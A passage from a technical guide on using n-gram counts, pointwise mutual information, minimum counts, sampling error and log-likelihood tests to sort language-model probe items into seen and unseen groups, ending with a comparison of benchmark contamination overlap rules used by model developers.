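| very / very / good | 0.001 | 20,000 | 14.3 bits |
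| very very / good | 0.2 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| very / very good | 0.1 | 200 | 7.6 bits |

The simple score is 14.3 bits, the same as for the first trigram in the earlier comparison, because the token counts and the trigram count match. The minimum is 6.6 bits. The difference of about 7.6 bits is the PMI of "very very", which occurs 2,000 times compared with an expected 10.

Repetition inflates the simple score because a word that has just occurred in a text is usually much more likely to occur again there than its frequency in the whole corpus suggests. People double words for emphasis, song lyrics repeat them, and web pages contain tables with the same entry in every cell. The expected count doesn't account for this, so it is far too low for many doubled tokens. The effect is strongest for rare tokens. If a token occurs 1,000 times in a corpus of a billion tokens, the expected count of its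 doubled form is 0.001. One web page with that token ten times in a row gives the doubled form a count of 9 and a PMI of about 13 bits.

Pairs of very common function words can have negative PMI. For example, the earlier invented counts for "the the" give a PMI of about −6 bits.

Ranking AAB trigrams by the simple formula will therefore tend to put tokens that often occur twice in a row at the top, whatever the third token is. Thoma and Roth used this formula to choose trigrams with repeated tokens. Taking the minimum over cuts mostly fixes the problem for AAB and ABB, because one cut keeps the two equal tokens together. It works less well for ABA, because every cut separates the two A's. If A often recurs two positions later, whatever stands in between, every cut will still give too low an expected count.

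### Length and normalised PMI

Longer sequences tend to get higher simple PMI scores because most words in ordinary sentences are more predictable from the words before them than their overall frequency suggests. For example, if a token makes up one ten-thousandth of a corpus but follows a certain phrase one time in a hundred, adding it to the phrase raises the score by 6.6 bits, because the token is a hundred times as frequent there as it is overall.

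The minimum over cuts also varies with sequence length, so Levine and colleagues ranked sequences of two, three, four and five words separately. Testers should also rank each length separately rather than compare a trigram's score of 8 bits with a pair's score of 6.

The tokenizer also affects length, because it can split one word into several tokens. Levine and colleagues give the example of "eigenvalue", which is split into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". These tokens are very strongly associated, since "igen" hardly occurs outside words of this kind. If a probe item contains such a word, most of its simple score may come from that word's spelling. Taking the minimum over cuts helps here too, as long as the item has a cut elsewhere where the association is weaker. Counting words instead of tokens avoids the problem.

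A related difficulty is that the highest possible PMI depends on how rare the sequence is. Suppose two tokens always occur together. If they do so 100,000 times in a billion tokens, their PMI is 13.3 bits. If they do so only once, their PMI is 29.9 bits. The rarer pair scores more than twice as high, even though neither pair's tokens ever occur apart.

In 2009, the linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed dividing PMI by this maximum. *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration* (2024), which uses the measure to predict which song lyrics people like, gives the formula for a pair in terms of probabilities. In counts, it is

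normalised PMI(xy) = PMI(xy) / ( −log₂( C(xy)/N ) )

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the two tokens occur only together and 0 if they occur together as often as they would by chance.

For n tokens, the simple PMI can reach n − 1 times this denominator, so the tester must also divide by n − 1 (2 for three tokens) to keep the upper limit at 1. The minimum over cuts needs no extra divisor because it cannot exceed the denominator at any length. In the "very very good" example, the denominator is 25.6 bits, so the simple score becomes 14.3 / (2 × 25.6), or 0.28, and the minimum becomes 6.6 / 25.6, or 0.26.

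*Two Roads Diverged* (2016), a study of word networks on Twitter, gives two reasons for normalising PMI: it sets an upper limit and reduces the influence of rare words. The second is only partly true. A pair that occurs once, made of two tokens that occur nowhere else, has a normalised PMI of 1, the highest possible score, even if it is just two typing errors in a row. A minimum count is therefore still needed.

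### Zero counts

If a sequence never occurs in the corpus, its actual count is 0, so its PMI is the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. If one of its tokens never occurs either, the expected count is also 0, and PMI is undefined.

Programs differ in how they score sequences that never occur. *OntoCat* (2016), a system for sorting passages of software documentation, sets normalised PMI to −1 when two terms never occur together. Other programs replace every negative value with 0, a variant known as positive PMI. A sequence that never occurs then gets the same score as one that occurs a thousand times, if a thousand is the number expected by chance. A tester using a ready-made program needs to find out which rule it follows.

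A PMI of minus infinity also doesn't show whether a sequence's absence is surprising. Of the two invented trigrams in a billion tokens, the first had an expected count of 0.001 and the second an expected count of 1,000. If neither had occurred, both would have a PMI of minus infinity. The first trigram's absence would mean almost nothing, because chance predicts a count of about zero. The second's absence would mean that something, perhaps a rule of grammar, was keeping the tokens apart.

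A single occurrence raises the first trigram's PMI from minus infinity to about 10 bits, with no possible value in between. A finite negative score is possible only when the expected count is above 1. Church and Hanks could rarely observe that two words occur together less often than chance, because in their small corpora the expected count was far below 1 for two words that each occur ten times per million. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the expected count for such a pair is 100, and a count of 5 would be clear evidence that the words occur together less often than chance. For trigrams of uncommon words, though, the expected count is still below 1 even in a corpus of that size.

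PMI is no better than the count at identifying unseen items, because it is negative infinity or undefined for every sequence with a count of zero. A low finite score doesn't mean that an item is new, since "the the" occurred 40,000 times but scored −6 bits. A low score also doesn't mean that a phrase describes something implausible. As Porada notes, a person breathing is more plausible than a person dying, but people write about dying more often because readers already assume that people breathe.

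The tester should record each probe item's actual and expected counts alongside its PMI. For "two proud parents", the entry would be 600 actual occurrences, 150 expected at the weakest cut, and a PMI of 2.0 bits.

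## Setting the minimum count

PMI is least reliable for the rarest sequences, which also tend to score highest. A trigram with an expected count of 0.001 scores about 10 bits if it occurs once, and there are so many possible trigrams that some are bound to occur by chance, without any cohesion between their words. Suppose a corpus has its tokens in random order, and a million different trigrams each have an expected count of 0.001. About a thousand of them will occur once and score about 10 bits. PMI would rank them all above "two proud parents", which has a simple score of 7.6 bits from 600 occurrences.

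Rare pairs can also get the highest PMI in real text. Church and Hanks rank the objects of the verb "drink" in Associated Press news by PMI. The top three entries occur three times each, and the first, "martinis", scores 12.6 bits. "Water" occurs 43 times, the most on the list, but ranks second from last with 7.2 bits. The counts imply that "martinis" was never the object of any other verb in that text, so 12.6 bits was the highest score any noun could get with "drink". A noun that occurred only once, as the object of "drink", would have scored the same.

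The danger depends on how the tester chose the items. Taking them from the top of a PMI ranking, as Thoma and Roth did, favors items that occurred by chance. A tester who looks up a fixed list of 200 trigrams, each with an expected count of 0.001, should expect only 0.2 chance occurrences in total. If one of those trigrams occurs, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a single occurrence is still far too little to measure how strongly the tokens are associated.

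A very low minimum would remove the purely random accidents. Of the million trigrams above, the expected number that occur twice is about 0.5, and the chance that any occurs three times is about 1 in 6,000. The higher minimums that researchers use are still justified, because scores based on few occurrences are imprecise and because the occurrences of a phrase cluster together in real text.

### The sampling error of a count

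A tester who searches the model's whole training corpus gets an exact count, but another corpus of the same kind might give a different one. This uncertainty matters when the tester treats PMI as a property of the phrase. It matters even more when the tester uses a proxy corpus, because its counts may differ from those in the training corpus.

Suppose the occurrences are independent of one another and rare. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A count of c is therefore typically off by about √c, which is a relative error of 1/√c. A small relative error changes the natural logarithm by the same amount, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts that to bits:

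standard error of log₂(c) ≈ 1.44 / √c

The last column of this table gives the long-run averages compatible with each count at the 95% level, computed directly from the Poisson distribution.

| Count | Standard error | Compatible averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 bits | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 0.46 bits | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 20 | 0.32 bits | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| 100 | 0.14 bits | 81.4 to 121.6 |

The approximation fails at counts near 1. For a single occurrence, it gives an error of 1.44 bits in either direction, but the averages compatible with that count range from 0.025 to 5.6. So the true PMI could be anywhere from 5.3 bits below the computed score to 2.5 bits above it.

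PMI also depends on the counts of the parts. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives the variance for a pair, here with natural logarithms:

variance of PMI(xy) ≈ 1/C(xy) − 1/C(x) − 1/C(y) + 2·C(xy)/(C(x)·C(y)) − 1/N

When both tokens are much more common than the pair, the first term dominates and the formula reduces to the simple one above. For "two proud parents", which occurs 600 times, the standard error is about 0.06 bits.

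Fan tested the formula on simulated text. For medium and frequent words, the actual error was 68% to 90% of the predicted error. Fan attributes at least part of this gap to approximation error. But the simulation's formula adds the terms for the two single words, while the theorem subtracts them, and this difference alone would explain most of the gap. Fan left rare words out of the comparison because their pair counts were too small for the theory to hold.

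A tester can also set the minimum count from the largest standard error they will accept. A standard error below 0.5 bits requires at least 9 occurrences, below 0.3 bits requires 24, and below 0.1 bits requires 209. These figures assume that occurrences are independent, which Fan acknowledges is not true of natural text.

### Twenty occurrences on one page

Burstiness, the tendency of words to recur within a document, also inflates the PMI of doubled tokens. Church measured it in Associated Press news in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), where the name "Noriega" appeared in about 0.6% of stories. If mentions were independent, the chance of two in one story would be 0.6% squared, or about 1 in 28,000. The actual chance was about three quarters of 0.6%, or about 1 in 220.

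The strength of the effect depends much more on the kind of word than on its frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 stories. When the first half of a story contained "Kennedy", the second half did too in 27% of cases, compared with 5% for "except". Church found that names and technical terms repeat most, and function words, clichés and ordinary first names least. The simple formula therefore understates sampling error most for probe items built from distinctive content words.

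Twenty occurrences on one page amount to little more than one event, since they all depend on somebody having written that page. If documents are independent but occurrences within a document are not, and the documents contain m₁, m₂, … occurrences, the error becomes

standard error ≈ 1.44 · √(m₁² + m₂² + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

With one occurrence per document, this is the earlier formula again. For a count of 20, the result depends heavily on how the occurrences are spread:

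| Where the 20 occurrences are | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 documents with one each | 0.32 bits |
| 10 documents with two each | 0.46 bits |
| One document with 11, nine with one each | 0.82 bits |
| One document | 1.44 bits |

This is why a tester needs a minimum number of documents as well as a minimum count. Even a phrase that meets both can have an unreliable PMI. In the earlier invented example, "two proud parents" occurred 600 times on one page of birth announcements and 300 times in separate documents. It would pass any reasonable document minimum, but the standard error of its PMI is 0.96 bits, compared with 0.05 if all 900 occurrences were independent. The simplest remedy is to count the phrase once per document. This lowers the count to 301 and the PMI by 1.6 bits, which makes the estimate conservative.

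Church's second method gives a quick check for clustering that also works for n-grams. The tester divides the number of documents that contain the item at least twice by the number that contain it at all. A ratio near zero means the simple error formula is probably adequate, provided the documents aren't copies of one another.

*Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora* reports that the traditional way of testing word frequencies produces many false positives because it ignores burstiness and assumes that a word is equally likely to occur at any position in a text.

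### Minimum counts in use

Published minimums vary widely, partly because they apply to different things. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) sets a minimum for single words. It uses PMI to check whether word associations give away the answers to Winograd sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two nouns and the reader needs common sense to tell which. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) sets a minimum for words combined with their grammatical role. *Losing My Composure* (2026), which examines compound words in historical text, sets one for the words associated with each compound.

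| Source | Minimum | Applied to | Corpus | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Losing My Composure* | 3 | Associated words | Periods of up to 50 years | Removes noise |
| Church and Hanks | 6 | Word pairs | 15 to 44 million words | Scores unstable at small counts |
| Levine and colleagues | 11 | Sequences of 2 to 5 words | 16 GB of text | None |
| Thoma and Roth | 20 | Token trigrams | BooksCorpus, or a third of OpenWebText | None |
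| *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* | 100 | Words with their grammatical role | WikiText-103 | Stability |
| Abdou and colleagues | 200 | Single words | BERT's training text | None |

Church and Hanks called their threshold "simple but arbitrary". They would have preferred to discard pairs that were not statistically significant, but that required estimating the variance of the count, which they considered beyond the scope of their paper. They didn't apply the threshold to the "drink" list, which has several entries with two or three occurrences.

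A minimum count for single words is much less effective than a minimum count for the whole sequence. If two words each occur 200 times in a corpus of 3 billion words, their expected count as an adjacent pair is about 0.000013, so one accidental occurrence scores 16 bits. Without the single-word minimum, one occurrence could score up to about 31 bits, so the minimum lowers the highest possible score but doesn't exclude accidental pairs.

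For trigrams, 20 occurrences is a defensible minimum. It keeps the error in the PMI score to about a third of a bit if the occurrences are independent, and under half a bit if they come two to a document. This minimum is for trusting the score, not for judging how many copies a model needs before its behaviour changes.

### Whether the minimum should grow with the corpus

The standard error of PMI depends on the phrase's count and not on the size of the corpus, so a minimum of 20 gives the same precision in a billion tokens as in a trillion. If the minimum were scaled with corpus size, Church and Hanks's six in 15 million words would become 400,000 in a trillion. That would exclude a phrase with 300,000 occurrences, even though its PMI is accurate to a few thousandths of a bit.

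The sources of rare sequences do change. In a trillion tokens of web text, 20 occurrences of an odd string can easily come from one template or from one article that several sites copied. Raising the minimum count is a crude defence, since a template may produce thousands of copies. Requiring the sequence to appear in several documents with different surrounding text addresses the problem directly.

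In large corpora, a minimum on the actual count alone can also discard useful PMI values. The earlier pair with an expected count of 100 and an actual count of 5 has a PMI of −4.3 bits, which a minimum of 20 would discard. But a count of 5 is compatible with averages only up to 11.7, so the true PMI is almost certainly below −3 bits. A better rule is to use the PMI if either the actual or the expected count reaches the minimum.

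### Partial scans and zeros

For GPT-2, Thoma and Roth scanned a third of OpenWebText, so their minimum count of 20 corresponds to roughly 60 occurrences in the whole collection. For a trigram found exactly 20 times, the standard error of that estimate is about 11, if the scanned third is random and the occurrences are independent. Scanning a third of the collection doesn't shift PMI up or down on average, because the corpus size and all the counts shrink together, but it makes the standard error of PMI √3 times as large.

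A count of zero in a partial scan does not rule out occurrences in the rest of the corpus. If an n-gram's expected count in the scanned part is m, the Poisson probability of finding none is e^(−m). This probability falls to 5% when m is about 3, so a count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to about 3 (the rule of three). If the tester scanned a third of the corpus, a zero is compatible with up to about 9 occurrences in the whole corpus.

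The rule works best when the scanned share is small, and it is slightly too cautious when that share is a third. If the corpus contains exactly k independent copies, the chance that all of them fall in the unscanned two thirds is (2/3)^k, which is 5.9% for 7 copies and 3.9% for 8. Clustering raises the limit, because all the copies in one document are scanned or missed together. The limit then applies to documents, each of which may contain the phrase many times. If the files are sorted by date or website and the scanned third is the first third of them, neither calculation holds.

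The same reasoning applies to a proxy corpus. A zero in a proxy a tenth the size of the training corpus is compatible with about 30 occurrences in the training corpus, even if the two contain the same kind of text. In practice they differ, so the real limit is higher. A zero from a complete scan of the training corpus has no sampling error, but the scan can still miss occurrences with different spelling or formatting, as any exact search can.

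### Good-Turing estimation

Many sequences are missing from a corpus only because it is finite. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (Dagan, Lee and Pereira, 1999) reports that IBM researchers examined 366 million words of English and found that 14.7% of the word triples in any new text would be missing from that corpus.

Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the counts in a corpus to predict what share of the n-grams in further text of the same kind will be new. Suppose a corpus has a billion trigram positions, and 150 million different trigrams occur in it exactly once. If we set aside one position at random, there is a 15% chance that its trigram occurs nowhere else in the corpus and would have looked new. So about 15% of the trigrams in further text of the same kind should also be new.

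The method also corrects low counts. If N₁ trigrams occur once, N₂ occur twice and so on, the adjusted count for a trigram that occurs r times is

r* = (r + 1) · N₍ᵣ₊₁₎ / Nᵣ

If 30 million trigrams in the example occur twice, compared with the 150 million that occur once, a trigram that occurs once gets an adjusted count of 2 × 30/150, or 0.4. This means that trigrams seen once would occur 0.4 times on average in a second corpus of the same size. Using 0.4 instead of 1 lowers their PMI by 1.3 bits. Church used a more direct version of this correction, which takes all the items with a given count in one half of a corpus and finds their average count in the other half.

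Good-Turing estimation applies the same correction to every trigram with the same count, so it can't identify which of them occurred by chance. It also assigns some probability to sequences that never occurred, which is useful for predicting new text but wrong for recording what the pretraining data contained.

Adding a small number to avoid zeros is even riskier with PMI. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares the vocabulary of benchmarks with that of training corpora, and gives absent words a count of one while leaving all other counts unchanged. This does little harm because nearly all the words occur. It would be a serious mistake with trigrams, because an absent trigram with an expected count of 0.001 would get a PMI of about 10 bits, the same as if it had occurred once.

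### Discounting and confidence limits

A hard minimum of 20 treats 19 occurrences as worthless and 20 as sufficient. It also discards low counts, which are weak evidence individually but useful in aggregate. Dagan and colleagues found that removing all word pairs that occurred only once made one family of methods for estimating word-pair probabilities noticeably less accurate, although it barely affected the standard method.

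Discounting keeps every item and lowers the scores of rare ones. *Tangut Word Segmentation under Extreme Resource Scarcity* (2026), which uses a small corpus of an extinct language, subtracts 0.5 from the count of each pair and replaces negative scores with zero. The subtraction lowers the score of a pair with one occurrence by 1 bit and that of a pair with 20 occurrences by 0.04 bits. That may be enough for character pairs in a small corpus. It does very little for trigrams, since a chance trigram that occurs once and scored 10 bits still scores 9.

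A lower confidence limit accounts for the precision of each item's PMI estimate. The tester subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the PMI to get a value that the true PMI exceeds with about 95% confidence. For "two proud parents", this lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.9 bits. At small counts, the tester should take the limit from the Poisson distribution instead. For a count of 1, this lowers the score by 4.3 bits, so the accidental score of 10 bits drops to 5.7.

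That is still well above zero because 95% confidence, though reasonable for one item chosen in advance, is far too lax for the best of a million. A tester who selects items from a ranking needs a much stricter level, such as one in a million, which lowers the accident's limit to −10 bits. The confidence limit also assumes independence, so for clustered items it should use the standard error that accounts for repetition within documents. Another drawback is that the limit combines the strength of the association with the amount of evidence for it, so two phrases with the same PMI get different limits if one is more common.

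### The log-likelihood ratio

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed measuring the evidence for an association separately. The method sorts all positions in the corpus into four groups: x followed by y, x followed by something else, something else followed by y, and neither. Each group has an actual count k and a count E expected under independence. The log-likelihood ratio is

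G² = 2 · (sum over the four groups of k · ln(k/E))

G² compares how well two explanations fit the counts, one in which y is equally likely after x and elsewhere, and one in which its probability differs between the two. If y is equally likely in both cases, G² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.8 about 0.1% of the time.

Older tests, such as chi-squared, assume that counts are roughly normally distributed, which is badly wrong for rare events. In Dunning's example, a word has an expected count of 0.01 in a sample of 100 words. The true chance of finding it at least once is about 1 in 100, but the normal approximation gives about 3 in 10²³. Of the 2,693 word pairs Dunning analysed in 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank, only 11 were common enough for the chi-squared test, and all 11 contained "the".

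This table also compares the methods on real pairs. Its scores are calculated from Dunning's counts, except for the three highest values in the last column.

| Pair | Count | PMI | Discounted PMI | Lower 95% limit | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sees posibilities" | 1 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| "natel c" | 3 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 61.6 |
| "mineral water" | 10 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 167.2 |
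| "the swiss" | 110 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 270.7 |

The misspelled "sees posibilities" has the highest PMI possible for any pair in this text. It still ranks first after discounting, and it ranks above "mineral water" even when pairs are ranked by the lower limit. Only G² ranks it last. A minimum count of 6 would have removed both it and "natel c".

G² has its own weaknesses. It increases with frequency, so it ranks "the swiss" first even though the two words are only weakly associated. If every count in a corpus doubles, G² doubles too, and in a trillion tokens almost any pair departs significantly from chance. G² is also high for pairs that occur less often than expected. The invented pair "the the" would score nearly 5 million, so the tester has to check whether the observed count is above or below the expected one. Clustered occurrences also inflate G², because the formula assumes that occurrences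 are independent.

Dunning suggested that Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of the counts directly, might do better still. *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (Moore, 2004) compared the two methods on word associations between languages.

For probe items, G² works best for filtering out word combinations that could be due to chance, and PMI then measures the strength of association in the rest. A trigram must first be split in two, preferably at the point that gives the lowest PMI. For "two proud parents", that split is between "two" and "proud parents". G² is then about 765, so chance can't explain the 600 occurrences if they are independent of one another, but the PMI is still only 2.0 bits.

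## Sorting items into seen, unseen and undecided

To compare a model's results on seen and unseen items, the tester has to sort the items by their n-gram counts and PMI. The tester should write down the sorting rule before running the model, because many cutoffs are defensible, and a tester who tries several after seeing the scores will probably find one that gives the hoped-for result.

A workable rule looks like this:

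- An item is seen if it occurs at least 20 times and in at least 10 documents. Where cohesion matters, its PMI must also be at least 1 bit.
- An item is unseen if its own count and the counts of its near variants are all zero.
- Every other item is undecided.

The minimum of 20 limits the error in PMI. The other two figures are judgement calls, and another tester could reasonably choose 5 documents or 2 bits.

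The rule should also list near variants, such as versions with different capitalisation, line breaks or spelling. In a grammar test, "two proud parent" doesn't belong on that list, because it is the ungrammatical form being compared with "two proud parents". A zero count from a proxy corpus or a partial scan supports only the weaker label "unseen in the searched text".

The PMI condition checks cohesion, which matters when testing whether the model treats a phrase as a fixed unit. A tester who only wants to know whether the phrase appeared in the pretraining data can drop this condition.

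### Six items

The six phrases below come from an invented corpus of a trillion tokens, and all the numbers are invented too. Each phrase's expected count is the one at its weakest cut.

| Item | Count | Documents | Count of variants | Expected count | PMI | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two proud parents | 600 | 550 | 215 | 150 | 2.0 | Seen |
| three new cars | 4,000 | 3,900 | 700 | 3,800 | 0.1 | Seen, or undecided if cohesion matters |
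| nine wizened crones | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.02 | 8.2 | Undecided |
| four grumpy wizards | 450 | 2 | 12 | 0.05 | 13.1 | Undecided |
| seven silent sisters | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 0.4 | −∞ | Undecided |
| three happy plumbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −∞ | Unseen |

"Three new cars" is common but not cohesive. "Nine wizened crones" is too rare to call seen, even though it is cohesive. "Four grumpy wizards" has a high count, but nearly all of its occurrences come from one page.

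"Seven silent sisters" never occurs in lower case in the pretraining data, but "Seven Silent Sisters", the title of a novel, occurs 3,000 times. The capitalized version has different tokens, so the phrase is undecided.

"Three happy plumbers" is unseen, although "three happy" occurs 9,000 times and "happy plumbers" 2,000 times. "Unseen" applies only to the whole sequence. As with "proud parents", the model could get the plural from the familiar pair "happy plumbers", so the tester has to deal with the parts separately.

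The tester can leave out the undecided items or analyse them as a middle group. Leaving them out makes the comparison between seen and unseen items cleaner but uses fewer items. Analysing them as a middle group provides a check, because the model's score on them should fall between its scores on the seen and unseen items if exposure helps.

### Two kinds of error

A tester can mistakenly classify an item from the training data as unseen. This error weakens the evidence that the model learned the rule, because memorized items raise the score on the unseen group.

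The opposite error is to label an item as seen when it barely appeared in the pretraining data. This weakens a finding that familiarity makes no difference, because such items dilute any effect in the seen group. Wrongly labelling items as unseen also weakens that finding.

Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar items right and 70% of new ones. If 30% of the items labeled seen are really new, that group scores 84%. If 20% of the items labeled unseen are really familiar, that group scores 74%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 10. In general, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error shares, here 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5.

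This assumes the errors are random. Random errors tend to make the measured difference between seen and unseen items smaller than the true one. But if the search misses items that contain apostrophes, and those items are also hard, the errors can create a false difference or hide a real one.

Items whose matches are rare in the training text shouldn't go into the unseen group. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared rules for finding test questions in the training text of Llama 1 and Pythia models. They judged each rule by how much a model's score on a whole benchmark exceeded its score on the questions the rule left as clean. When they ignored matching pieces that occurred fewer than five times, the clean group generally included questions on which the models had an advantage. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a few occurrences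 can give a model an advantage.

### Cutoffs, rankings and ranges

A tester can replace the cutoff with a ranking and take the top items, as Thoma and Roth did with PMI. This guarantees enough items, but an item's class then depends on what else is on the list. For example, "nine wizened crones" could rank near the top of a list of odd phrases but near the bottom of a list of clichés.

Splitting a list in half has the same drawback. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) cut test items into overlapping pieces of seven tokens and look up each piece's count. They score each piece from 1 to 10 by the decile of its count, average the scores for each item, and split the items at the median. This is a sensible way to test whether more popular items are easier, but the less popular half may still consist of sequences that appeared many times in the pretraining data. A fixed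 cutoff means the same thing when the list changes, though it may leave few items in a class.

Govindarajan and Biester (2025), in *Dark & Stormy*, show how to report results without depending on one cutoff. They study sentences from the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, whose entrants try to write the worst opening to a novel. They count how often each adjective-noun pair, such as "indigent zucchini", occurs in the DCLM corpus. Their graph plots, for every count, the share of pairs that occur that many times or fewer, so readers can choose their own cutoff. For example, 10% of pairs in the contest sentences occur 100 times or fewer, compared with 4% in ordinary novel openings and 6% in jokes.

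A behavioural test can have a similar display. In this invented example, the model scores 70% on 300 unseen items out of 1,000.

| Minimum count | Seen items | Undecided items | Score on seen items | Difference from unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 550 | 150 | 80% | 10 points |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 82% | 12 points |
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 85% | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 680 | 90% | 20 points |

The difference grows with the minimum count, as expected if exposure helps. If it appeared only at a minimum count of 20, chance would be a more likely explanation. The last row has only 20 seen items, so its difference has a standard error of about 7 points. The main result is still the row for the minimum the tester fixed in advance.

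Singh and colleagues also plot results over all thresholds, but then select the threshold with the statistically clearest gain for each model and benchmark. This suits their purpose of estimating how much contamination inflates a score. Using the selected results as evidence that seen items score higher would be circular, because the selection favours thresholds at which they do. Singh and colleagues warn that a search through unsuitable rules may find one that merely picks out easy questions.

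### What the two groups must have in common

Frequent phrases tend to use common words and describe ordinary things, which makes them easier for a model whether or not it memorized them. If the seen and unseen groups differ in these ways, a difference in their scores is weak evidence that exposure affected performance.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, for example, the model scored 37.0 on the 8,898 questions from DROP, a reading comprehension test, that overlapped with its training text and 29.5 on the other 638. The higher score may not reflect memorization, because the matching documents contained only the passages, which the test supplies anyway, and none of the questions or answers. According to the paper, the more likely explanation is that the 638 questions came from a slightly different distribution.

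Seen and unseen items should have the same number of tokens, because a word or phrase with more tokens usually has a higher total surprisal. Their tokens should also be about equally common. Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs in test sentences with synonyms, which were generally rarer in the training corpora. Accuracy on three tests of reasoning and word prediction fell by 16% to 28% of its original level. They conclude that the models rely too much on familiar wording, but the new sentences had both rarer words and less familiar sequences, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Some replacements may also have changed the meaning, since a language model used to check a sample classified about 5% of them as not equivalent.

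The seen and unseen groups should be equally grammatical and plausible. People can rate plausibility, but the tested model's probabilities shouldn't be used for this because they are also what the test measures. For a minimal pair, the tester should look up both strings. If "two proud parents" occurs 600 times and "two proud parent" never does, the counts alone favour the right answer.

Word and bigram counts are the hardest properties to match between seen and unseen items. Suppose a tester wants an unseen partner for "two proud parents" whose words and bigrams are just as common. Its expected count would also be 150, so a count of zero would suggest that the phrase is ungrammatical or absurd, which would make it unsuitable as a partner.

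A count of zero is unremarkable only if the expected count is about 3 or less. A seen item with an expected count that low and at least 20 occurrences has a PMI of at least log₂(20/3), or about 2.7 bits. Fair unseen partners therefore exist mainly for cohesive, high-PMI items, so a PMI cutoff is practical even when the question is only about exposure.

If the tester finds too few good matches, they can include length, token counts and part counts in a regression. This keeps more items but requires assumptions about how each factor affects the score.

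### Overlap rules for long items

Developers also search for pieces of long benchmark questions, but their rules differ on how long a piece should be and how many must match. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the early rules, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives OpenAI's later one. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic models, is an example of current practice.

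| Model | Length of a piece | Result that counts as overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8-gram | None for single items; the developers reported the share of a test set's pieces that occur |
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 words for most tests | Any piece occurs |
| PaLM | 8-gram | At least 70% of the pieces occur |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Any of three random pieces occurs |
| Jais 3 | 8 tokens | Weighted share of at least 0.8 |

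There is still no standard n-gram length. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules developers have disclosed, in which the length ranges from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The weighting in the last row comes from Ai2's tool decon, which gives rare pieces more weight than common ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the method, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses it with pieces of 8 tokens for questions instead of the default 5. A high count for a short probe item such as "two proud parents" means more exposure to the item itself, but a high count for a piece of a question, such as "which of the following statements is true", shows only that the piece doesn't identify a particular question.

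The choice of rule can greatly change the result. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports that, for the reading test SQuAD, a PaLM-style rule with 4-grams and a 70% threshold flagged 0.04% of training documents, while a Llama 2-style rule with 6-grams and the same threshold flagged 76%.

The number of items counted as seen also depends on the length of the n-gram. Singh and colleagues found at least one match for 68% of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, when they used 8 tokens, but for only 34% when they used 10. The largest Llama 1 model did better on the questions matched only at 8 tokens, so the 10-token search had probably missed some questions the model had seen. In some languages, though, 8 tokens may cover very little text. *Jais 3* notes that one common tokenizer uses 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, so an 8-gram spans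 less than two words.

Short pieces also produce false alarms. In *Jais 3*, a single item matched 11,485 documents, because scripture and standard instructions appear in both benchmarks and ordinary text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports 190 matches between SQuAD and a corpus of synthetic text, all of which proved false on manual inspection.

Xu and colleagues had fewer false alarms with a stricter threshold, which required 80% of an item's pieces to match. A language model that checked the flagged questions classified 1% to 3% as false matches, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue. Another 11% to 30%, depending on the corpus, appeared without their answers. A model trained on the corpus would have been exposed to these questions but couldn't have learned the answers from those matches.

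Another weakness is that the matching pieces may be scattered over the training text, as *Llama 2* (2023) points out. Singh and colleagues address this by scoring only the longest unbroken match. With this rule, they found a significant advantage on overlapping questions in 54 of 91 model-benchmark combinations, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules.

No exact-match rule reliably finds rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for problems whose solution would also solve a benchmark problem, and no published rule they tried removed more than 6.5% of the pairs they found. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because 63% of the pairs from CodeForces, a collection of programming contest problems, shared an algorithm but had different statements. Learning an algorithm from one problem and using it on another is arguably what a test should reward. This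 defense is much weaker for paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that tolerates changed words, flagged 36 benchmark items that exact search had missed, and manual checks confirmed contamination in some of them.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines the methods. It measures overlap in runs of 8 and 13 words and compares texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then uses a language model to judge the closest candidates. This should catch more paraphrases, but another tester can't reproduce the model's judgements as easily as a count.

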